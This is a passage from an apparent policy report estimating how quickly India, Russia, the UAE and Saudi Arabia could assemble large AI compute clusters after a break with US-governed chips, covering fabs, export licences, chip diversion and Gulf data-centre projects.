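India's chip programme is also short of money. Yadav (2026) reports in *ISM 2.0 Marks 'Landmark Year' for India's Semiconductor Push* that the government hopes to add four to five fabs. If each cost as much as Dholera, a 40 percent subsidy for all of them would come to $18 to $22 billion, more than the whole programme's budget. NITI Aayog estimates that the industry needs $135 to $180 billion over ten years, including $45 to $60 billion from the government.

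India has made more progress in chip assembly and packaging. Nine of the 12 projects the government had approved by July were packaging plants, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, and Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi had begun commercial production. By September, five of the 12 were producing, according to a government factsheet quoted in Prokerala's *India goes for big push towards self-reliance in semiconductors* (2026).

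These plants do not do the kind of packaging that AI chips need. Micron's packages ordinary memory. CG Semi's $870 million plant will start at 200 million chips a year (Stan, 2026, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*), and volumes that high mean small, cheap chips. The closest to AI packaging is a plant that the American company 3D Glass Solutions plans to build in the eastern state of Odisha, with a capacity of 13,200 stacked modules a year. At that rate, packaging the smaller target of 100,000 chips would take about seven and a half years.

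### Many designers, few process engineers

About a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, many of them in foreign companies' design centres. India can design more advanced chips than it can make. In October 2025 the government announced an Indian 7-nanometre processor, described in the Press Information Bureau's *Powering Next-Generation Technology* (2025), but no Indian fab will be able to make it for years.

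India's training has also favored chip design over manufacturing. The government says 68,000 students have learned chip design at 315 universities. But NITI Aayog finds shortages of people for fabrication, advanced packaging and testing, and says India is well behind in research facilities for hardware. It proposes a National Fab Academy with teachers who have worked in foreign fabs, which suggests that India has few people with fab experience.

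In a rebuild, the designers could remove a lock from a chip's layout or adapt an AI chip to whichever foreign fab agreed to make it, though they would need American design software for most of this work. They could not raise the yield of a manufacturing process, a skill that Dholera's staff will only begin to learn in 2028.

### Who owns India's AI chips

The IndiaAI Mission, the national programme, had signed up 38,231 AI chips by March 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* gives a later total of 62,000 and a target of 200,000. But the government's Digital India site still listed more than 38,000 in November, so the lower figure is safer.

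According to figures in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), 77 percent of the chips in the first round of bidding were H100s or H200s. If the rest of the programme's chips are a similar mix, it has roughly 30,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of the smaller target.

The government owns hardly any of this. Fourteen companies won the bidding, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. Yotta's chief executive explains in Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission* that the providers buy and operate the chips and carry the investment risk, while the state subsidises the users. The main exception is a system of about 1.1 exaflops that the government has ordered for its own data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 8-bit operations, the system has only as much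 computing power as about 560 H100s.

Indian users have not fully used even this capacity. By August the programme had granted 9.3 million chip-hours to 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips could supply that much in ten days. Officials told Business Standard that demand was too weak, and that the providers would be free to sell capacity abroad. For the latest round of 10,000 chips, the government will buy five years of computing time in advance to keep the providers solvent.

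Planned private projects are much larger. Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia chips in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race*. If the chips are Blackwells, they would equal about 220,000 H100s. Reliance, the parent of Jio, has announced a site of at least a gigawatt at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Google is planning another with Indian partners at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, and Tata's data-centre business has agreed to supply OpenAI with 100 megawatts of capacity, which could grow to a gigawatt.

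In a break, the Indian government could use Reliance's and Yotta's chips more easily than Google's. Google can cut off remote access to its machines and stop maintaining them, even if Indian police hold the building. India's best preparation would be to let Reliance and Yotta buy chips before locks become standard.

### India's power supply and its permission to buy

India has enough electricity for either target. Installed capacity passed 500 gigawatts in 2025, and demand had peaked at about 250 gigawatts the year before, so the larger target's 1.4 gigawatts would be around half a percent of the peak. Much of the capacity is solar, however, and demand stays high after sunset, so there is less to spare at night and a cluster would then rely on coal. Coal would help India withstand a boycott, since the country mines more than a billion tonnes a year and does not depend on tankers for power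 as Taiwan does.

Money is not an obstacle either. India's GDP is about $4 trillion, and if it invested in AI at the American rate, it could pay for the smaller target in one month and the larger in ten months.

American permission to buy chips is less secure. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including India, to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, apart from certain exempt purchases. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main limits took effect. India is not among the five countries whose companies have needed American licences since November 2026, and it has joined Pax Silica. It can therefore buy as much as it can afford today, but the United States could impose a similar limit again, which would hold India to half the smaller target.

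### Russian fabs and their missed dates

The most advanced chips Russia makes in volume are 90-nanometre. Mikron, in Zelenograd near Moscow, makes them on 200-millimetre wafers with technology from the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. In 2022 it obtained a state loan to raise its output from about 3,000 to 6,000 wafers a month. Mikron announced a 65-nanometre process in 2014 but did not take it into volume production.

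A second Zelenograd company, Angstrem-T, bought used equipment from the American chipmaker AMD in the late 2000s with a loan from a state bank. The machines spent years in storage. The plant started up around 2016, and the company went bankrupt in 2019.

Before the war, Russian companies designed processors at home and had TSMC make them. The Baikal and Elbrus processors used TSMC's 28- and 16-nanometre processes. TSMC stopped these orders in February 2022. Russia kept the designers, who are in the same position as India's, except that they cannot legally order from TSMC.

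A Russian plan from April 2022 aimed for 28-nanometre production by 2030. In October 2023 a deputy industry minister, Vasily Shpak, brought that date forward to 2027 and added a target of 14 nanometres by 2030. These dates are implausible without imported lithography machines. The best Russian machine, which the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center finished in 2024 with the Belarusian company Planar, works at 350 nanometres, a level chipmakers elsewhere used in about 1995. Its 130-nanometre successor was due in 2026.

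A Russian Academy of Sciences institute in Nizhny Novgorod wants to skip directly to extreme ultraviolet lithography. In 2022 it planned a test machine for 2024 and a full machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips by 2028. Its 2025 roadmap is slower.

| Period | Process the machine should support | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 40 nm | more than 5 |
| 2029–2032 | 28 nm, perhaps 14 nm | more than 50 |
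| 2033–2036 | below 10 nm | more than 100 |

In three years, Russia's target date for a 7-nanometre-class machine slipped by five to eight years. The design makes its light from xenon instead of tin, which should keep the mirrors cleaner. But it uses a wavelength of 11.2 nanometres where ASML uses 13.5, so the institute would need its own mirrors and photoresist. The first machine would expose a field only 3 millimetres square, so printing a chip the size of an H100 would mean stitching together about 90 fields. ASML needed 12 to 14 years to get from its demonstration tools to 5-nanometre production, and Russia has not yet shown a comparable tool.

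### Russian computing power, people and energy

The known Russian AI machines are small and mostly date from before the embargo. Yandex, the internet company, has three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s between them. Sber, the state-controlled bank, built Christofari Neo with about 800, and the telecoms company MTS has 160. Together, these A100s amount to about 1,500 H100-equivalents by rated 8-bit speed. Moscow State University's MSU-270, which opened in 2023, has around 100 accelerators.

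Russia's AI strategy sets a goal of one exaflop by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. The 2022 figure matches the combined scores of Russia's seven entries on the Top500 list of supercomputers, so the goal probably uses the same 64-bit benchmark. Microsoft's Eagle scored 0.56 exaflops on that benchmark with 14,400 H100s. By that measure, Russia's goal is equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, a quarter of the smaller target.

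Sber presumably has more computing power than it has disclosed, because in November 2025 it released a 702-billion-parameter model that it said it had trained from scratch. Including the servers described below, Russia probably has 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents in total, though no reliable count exists.

Some of the people who could use a large cluster have left Russia. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, had gone abroad that year. Officials later claimed that most had returned. Russia also lost engineers in 2024, when Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business and kept Nebius, an AI cloud company, along with more than 1,000 staff, many of them engineers who had built Yandex's infrastructure. Nebius now runs large Nvidia clusters in Europe and the United States.

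Energy is Russia's strongest point. It has about 250 gigawatts of generating capacity and a record peak demand of under 180. Its energy ministry has estimated that cryptocurrency miners use 16 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 1.8 gigawatts, which is more than the larger target needs. The surplus is uneven, and the government has banned mining in several regions that are short of power, including southern Irkutsk. Mining sheds also lack the cooling and networks of an AI data centre. While the war with Ukraine lasts, a large cluster in European Russia would be within range of Ukrainian drones, which have already hit a chip plant in Bryansk.

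### Chips for missiles and servers for AI

Russia has kept its weapons factories supplied with Western chips since 2022. *Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne et al., 2022), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, identified at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian weapon systems. The Kyiv School of Economics later calculated that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below pre-sanctions levels.

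Chips reach Russia through resellers. A manufacturer sells them to a distributor, which sells them to a trading company in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. That company, or another that buys from it, ships them to Russia. When the US government blacklists a trading company, its owners can register a new one within days.

Russia's imports of missile chips do not show that it could import a frontier cluster, because missile chips are easier to obtain. A missile needs dozens of chips, many of which cost a few dollars and are also used in cars or industrial controllers. Distributors sell them by the million, the manufacturer seldom knows the final buyer, and a suitcase holds enough for many missiles. Engineers who cannot get one part can often redesign the board to use another.

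An AI server weighs more than 100 kilograms and costs about as much as a house. The smaller target would take 12,500 of them, or well over 1,000 tonnes, plus matching switches and cables. The few companies that make such servers record serial numbers and know their large customers. The servers also need spare parts for years. All this makes them harder to smuggle than microcontrollers, which work anywhere. Locks would widen the difference by disabling AI chips when their licences lapse.

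The only well-documented case of AI servers reaching Russia ran through India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The server model holds eight high-end Nvidia or AMD processors, and the shipments were worth $300 million, according to trade records. Many of the servers had reached India from Malaysia.

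If every server was full, a single trader supplied about 8,900 chips in five months, or 9 percent of the smaller target. Those chips would have several times the computing power of all the Russian machines on the Top500 list. At the same pace, reaching the smaller target would have taken four years and eight months and cost $3.4 billion. The channel lasted only until someone looked at the customs data. The resellers that WireScreen found may have replaced it, but no source shows how much they deliver to Russia.

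### What China might sell to Russia

China is the only large producer that might openly supply Russia after a break, but it has been less willing to share chips than the two countries' political ties would suggest. In 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported that Beijing had barred exports of Loongson processors to Russia because of their military importance. Chinese chipmakers that want Western tools and customers also have reason to fear American penalties. President Putin told his government and Sber in early 2025 to work with China on AI, but no large sale of Chinese AI chips has become public.

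Huawei is still short of chips for its Chinese customers, so China would be more likely to sell Russia time on computers in China than to sell it chips. China could then cut off Russia's access.

### How far each country is from a useful AI chip

The oldest process node that can produce a useful AI chip depends on whether the chip is for training models or running them. A reasonable limit for training is 16 to 12 nanometres. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100s, which TSMC made at 12 nanometres. Chips made at 28 nanometres can suffice for running models. Google used its first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip, in its data centres from 2015, although that chip could not train models and had about a hundredth of the H100's memory bandwidth.

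One way to measure each country's lag is to find when the leading manufacturers were at its current level and how long they took to advance from there. Those manufacturers reached volume production at 28 nanometres in 2011 and at 16 nanometres in 2015.

| | Best process | Leaders reached it in | Years to 28 nm | Years to 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India in 2026 | 180 nm, at a small state laboratory | 1999 | 12 | 16 |
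| India when Dholera opens | 90 nm | 2004 | 7 | 11 |
| Russia in 2026, imported machines | 90 nm | 2004 | 7 | 11 |
| Russia, own lithography | 350 nm | 1995 | 16 | 20 |

India and Russia will thus appear equally advanced in chipmaking in 2028, but India has a licence for a 28-nanometre process and a supplier of chipmaking machines. If Dholera adds that process in the early 2030s, India could make a chip similar to the first TPU. Chips from about 15,000 wafers, less than ten days of the fab's planned output, would match the smaller target in rated speed. However, their slow memory would make them poor at running large models.

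SMIC is a more realistic guide than TSMC to how quickly India or Russia could make more advanced chips. SMIC took about 14 years to get from 90 nanometres to 14, with imported machines and engineers from Taiwan.

Russia could try to make up for its older technology by building more chips. A 90-nanometre version of the first TPU would need roughly eight times the silicon and four to five times the electricity to do the same work as the original. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 1.5 gigawatts and about 300,000 of Mikron's small wafers, which is more than four years of its entire planned output. Engineers would have to connect some 17 million chips. This is physically possible, and Russia has enough electricity, but the machine could not train a frontier model and would probably run one badly.

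### What India and Russia could rebuild

**With no foreign help**, neither country could reach either target within 15 years. Russia is slightly better placed because it has a working fab and the beginnings of a lithography industry.

If Washington accepts the rebuild, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would probably supply India, which could then pass the larger target. Russia could rely on China at most. Chinese supplies might be enough for Russia to reach the smaller target and, if Chinese output grows quickly, eventually the larger.

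**In years**, for a break at the end of 2026 with no old unlocked chips left, the estimates are as follows.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| India, suppliers cooperate | 0.5–1.5 | 2–4 |
| India, no foreign help | more than 15 | more than 15 |
| Russia, China supplies chips | 1–4 | 4–10 |
| Russia, no foreign help | more than 15 | more than 15 |

No source gives these ranges. India would wait about seven months for its first chips, and to reach the larger target it would also have to finish one of the planned gigawatt sites. The estimates for Russia with Chinese supply assume that China spares up to a tenth of Huawei's output. At the 2026 rate, a tenth would meet the smaller target in a little over a year, and the upper end of the range allows for a much smaller share. The larger target would take ten years at a tenth of the million H100-equivalents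 that Epoch projects for 2028, but about a year at a tenth of its optimistic figure for 2030. The estimates without foreign help start from SMIC's 14 years and add time because neither country could import the machines that SMIC used.

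## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Like India and Russia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have no fab that could make an AI chip, but they have far more money to spend per head. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, holds about $900 billion, enough to buy a million H100s, the larger rebuilding target, twenty times over. Both countries also have plenty of fuel for power stations. They are a good test of whether a state without a chip industry can buy frontier compute.

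### What runs and what is still a plan

As recently as October 2023, neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had much AI compute. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed six large cloud companies for *Compute North vs. Compute South* and found three data-centre regions in the UAE, none of which offered Nvidia's main AI chips. Saudi Arabia had two regions, one of which offered the V100, a chip from 2017.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such project outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster built with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. In December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US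 AI campus* reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. The buildings are entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before the site opens. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

The Public Investment Fund owns Humain, the company behind most of Saudi Arabia's AI plans. Humain operates a cluster of AMD chips, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*, but has not said how large it is. Its next expansion uses about 27,000 Nvidia chips, and installation will start in late 2026 and continue in 2027 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia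 deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will use 50 of the expansion's 84 megawatts.

| Project | Status in December 2026 | Power | H100-equivalents when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, first two buildings | Built, in commissioning | 200 MW | 230,000 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, rest of Stargate UAE | Next part starting | 800 MW | 900,000 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, remainder | Planned | 4,000 MW | 4.6 million |
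| Humain's AMD cluster | Running | Not published | Not published |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | Installation starting | 84 MW | at least 62,000 |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia, first part | Under construction | 100 MW | 115,000 |

Most figures in the last column assume the same number of chips per megawatt as the Stargate site in Abilene, which had about 100,000 Blackwell chips on 200 megawatts at the end of 2025. Each Blackwell counts as 2.3 H100s. The Oxagon entry comes from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), which gives the planned total as 1.5 gigawatts.

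Humain's long-term plans are much larger than its funding. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports targets of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. At New Carlisle's cost of $32 billion per gigawatt, the 2030 target would cost about $61 billion. Humain is trying to raise $2.5 billion from outside investors for new data centres and hopes to list its shares by 2029, because the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state money. The fund could still pay for one cluster in an emergency, but its $900 billion of assets are not all cash.

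### Chips under American conditions

Until July 2026, large shipments of AI chips to either country needed American licences. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE and licences to add 60,400 more. That month the US Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. No public record shows how many of these chips arrived, but all of them together would give the UAE about 106,000 H100-equivalents, just above the smaller target of 100,000, and Saudi Arabia about 80,000.

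The UAE no longer needs most of these licences. In July 2026 the United States moved it into a more trusted group of countries. The Emirati government, G42 and American companies such as Amazon and xAI are among the buyers that can now import AI chips freely (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the war with Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States as reasons for the change.

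In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Hancock reports that G42's exemption lasts only until 2027 unless the company changes its structure. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which analysts see as a way to keep its access to chips after 2027. Such a sale would leave the UAE owning fewer chips, even as it hosted more.

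Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's new status and has long been in one of the country groups for which the United States restored licence requirements in November 2026. The same rule, according to Morrison Foerster, requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. A Gulf operator therefore cannot easily serve both American and Chinese customers.

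American policy could also change under a new administration. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the July rule promised favourable treatment to MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family business to make a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded testimony about the rule. A later administration could withdraw the exemption, but it could not take back chips that had already arrived.

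### Why fast power matters more than cheap power

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, models the costs, taxes and revenue of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over a twelve-year life in ten countries. The UAE came first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, before any allowance for the war. Saudi Arabia was not among the ten.

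The UAE owes its lead mainly to speed. The model uses an estimate of about 22 months from project approval to first operation there, compared with 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect an AI site first, while developers elsewhere wait for regulators and grid operators. The Abu Dhabi campus fits the estimate, since Khazna finished the first buildings there almost 19 months after breaking ground and still has to commission them.

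A one-year delay would cost the model's American site $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost it $441 million. A full site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month and spends less than 5 percent of its revenue on electricity. Cheap Gulf energy is therefore worth less to a developer than a quick power connection.

This ranking is fragile, because a 5 percent change in revenue shifts a site's value by 8.5 percent, far more than the gap between the two leaders. The construction times are more useful for judging a rebuild, because a government replacing governed chips would care little about revenue but would benefit from being able to build a new site in under two years. Fast construction would help it house the chips but not produce them.

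The power supply would be adequate for either target. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. This implies national demand of about 20 gigawatts, so the larger target's 1.4 gigawatts would be 7 percent of it. Saudi Arabia's grid is several times larger than the UAE's.

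### What the war with Iran changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed its location, near an air base that hosts American troops.

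The UAE has since been rethinking the campus. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the first phase would continue with extra protection, while the rest would probably move to several sites around the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

Splitting the campus across several sites would protect it from a single attack but make it less useful for training, because the state would need either much more network capacity between sites or training methods that exchange data less often.

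The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which slowed deliveries of building materials. Servers are light enough to fly in, but transformers and cooling equipment usually come by sea. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios. A six-month delay with moderately higher costs would leave the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States. A one-year delay, with construction 20 percent more expensive and war insurance costing 1 percent of capital spending a year, would put it 7.8 percent behind, in sixth place.

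Even the worse scenario may underestimate the cost of insurance. The same paper cites an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf had risen to $5 million, nineteen times its earlier level. If that buys a year of cover, the rate is 5 percent, five times what the scenario assumes. Insuring the $30 billion Stargate UAE at that rate would cost $1.5 billion a year. Private investors would need this insurance, though a government rebuilding for its own use could go without it.

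Investment has slowed less than these risks suggest. In September, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* that companies in both countries were continuing with their largest projects. A break with Washington would be a harder test, because the UAE relies on American forces and weapons to help defend the sites that Iran has threatened.

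### Hosting chips and controlling them

A country can have many AI chips on its soil and still control few of them. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), a later study by Lehdonvirta and his co-authors, separates three levels of control: where the chips are, the nationality of the data centre's owner, and the nationality of the chip supplier. The study covered nine cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the world market. It found that only 33 countries had any cloud region with AI chips, and 24 had chips suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

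The Gulf states do well on location but badly on suppliers, because Nvidia and AMD provide nearly all their AI chips. Ownership is mixed. Humain is a Saudi company, and G42 owns the buildings in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the Stargate cluster inside them.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked at who operates data centres outside the United States. They searched public reports for 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects with a recorded value of $360 billion.

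| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including within China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the total value because they include the biggest ones. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of the value is about 75 percent. The data end in late 2024, so they exclude the Abu Dhabi campus, and they probably undercount Chinese projects. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

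Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, they calculate that the US government could have a legal claim over 76 percent of the total. They stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on whether a government can enforce the claim and whether the company cooperates.

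The US government can order Oracle to switch off a customer in Abu Dhabi, while the UAE government can order the same site to keep running or can cut its electricity. The host government can therefore always stop the chips, but it would have more trouble running them without the operator.

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that keep data and staff inside the customer's country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services give governments more control in some areas but often rearrange their dependence on foreign suppliers. Local staff could help a government keep a seized site running, but the site would still need foreign chips and spare parts.

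### If a Gulf government seized an American-run campus

If the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi were full of unlocked Blackwell chips and police seized the site, the government would hold about 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the smaller target. The site would also have working power and cooling, and G42's staff already know the buildings.

The operator could respond within minutes by cancelling the passwords that control the servers, erasing its models and disconnecting the site from its own network. If it had warning, it might also install firmware that stopped the machines from starting. The government would then have to reset each server by hand, install new software and rebuild the network settings. xAI took 122 days to build a cluster with a similar number of chips from scratch, so one to four months seems a reasonable estimate for restarting a site whose cables are already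 in place. Firmware sabotage could make it take longer.

The government probably would not get OpenAI's models. Encryption can protect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) until they reach the chip, and an operator can erase stored copies remotely. The UAE could instead run openly published models or train its own. Its Technology Innovation Institute trained the large language model Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. That experience would be useful, although the cluster was far smaller than this one.

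How long the seized chips stayed useful would depend on their purpose. If 9 percent of them failed each year, the site would remain above the smaller target for almost nine years. Five to eight years is a safer estimate, because the operators would have to maintain liquid cooling and do without Nvidia's spare parts. The site would fall behind the frontier much sooner. It would start with about a fifth of the computing power of today's largest site. Two years later, at the current growth rate, it would have about 2 percent of the computing power of the largest site at that time.

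A full Stargate UAE would provide much more compute, about a million H100-equivalents. At the same failure rate, more than half of them would still work after seven years.

The government would gain far less from governed chips, because their last licences would expire within perhaps three months. It would keep the buildings, cooling and 200 megawatts of power. If it filled the buildings with Huawei chips with the same power use as those at Horinger, they would hold about 95,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what the Blackwells provided.

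Seizing a campus would also put Emirati assets abroad at risk. The UAE's trillion dollars of investments in the United States are worth more than thirty times the whole Stargate project, and the US government could freeze many of them and stop chip sales the same day. Many of the engineers the UAE needed might also leave, since foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of its population. The Emirati government would therefore have little reason to seize a campus unless it had already lost American supplies or expected to.

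### What money could buy instead

Abu Dhabi's investment in chipmaking has given it a large share of a profitable industry but no plant on its soil that could make processors. In 2009 it financed the purchase of AMD's fabs, which became GlobalFoundries, and its sovereign fund Mubadala still held about four fifths of the shares in 2025. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because it did not expect enough customers to justify the cost. It also never built a fab it had planned in Abu Dhabi.

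The older GlobalFoundries processes could still be useful. The American company Groq designed a 14-nanometre chip for them that runs language models using only on-chip memory, so it needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Its rated 8-bit speed is 38 percent of an H100's. At a yield of 60 percent, about 6,000 wafers would provide enough chips to match the smaller target. Saudi Arabia already has about 19,000 of these chips in Dammam, equal to about 7,000 H100s in rated 8-bit speed.

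But the chip is unsuited to training, and each one has so little memory that running a medium-sized model takes hundreds of them. GlobalFoundries also makes its 14-nanometre chips in New York State, where American law overrides the wishes of a foreign shareholder. A stake in TSMC or Samsung would have the same weakness, and either company's home government could block the purchase of a controlling stake.

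A fab in the Gulf would avoid that problem. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung had discussed Emirati projects that could cost more than $100 billion. The obstacles included a shortage of engineers, the need to desalinate and purify huge amounts of water, and American worries that chips would reach China. Neither company has started construction. TSMC took almost four years to start volume production in Arizona, so a Gulf fab approved today would be unlikely to make processors before 2031. It would still need imported memory and servicing by ASML's engineers.

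Chinese chips would arrive sooner, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home. China might still prefer Gulf customers to Russia, because they can pay in advance and have buildings ready. The UAE would lose its American exemption if it accepted Chinese chips in quantity, so doing so makes most sense after a break with the United States. The Gulf states could also buy diverted Nvidia chips. The UAE is a trading hub, so the estimate that a rich state would need one to three years to smuggle enough chips for the smaller target would apply to it, provided unlocked chips were still on the market.

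### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia could rebuild

**With no foreign help**, neither country could reach either target within 15 years. They lack fabs, toolmakers and experienced process engineers, and they could not quickly develop them with money alone.

If Washington accepts the rebuild, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are likely to cooperate, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could both pass the larger target. If Washington does not accept it, China is the only likely supplier, and it could probably provide enough for the smaller target.

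**In years**, for a break at the end of 2026 with no old unlocked chips left, the estimates are as follows.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, Washington and the other suppliers cooperate | 0.5–1 | 2–4 |
| Saudi Arabia, Washington and the other suppliers cooperate | 0.5–2 | 3–5 |
| Either country, China supplies chips | 1–3 | 4–10 |
| Either country, no foreign help | more than 15 | more than 15 |

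These ranges are estimates, because no source gives them. New chips would take about seven months to arrive, and the UAE already has buildings for the smaller target. The larger target would require building the rest of Stargate UAE, which would take about two years at the pace in the Carnegie model and up to four if the war resumed. Saudi Arabia's ranges are longer because its largest sites are at an earlier stage. The Chinese row is based on the same assumption as Russia's, that Huawei spares up to a tenth of its output. Its upper limit for the smaller target is shorter than Russia's because the Gulf states can pay more.
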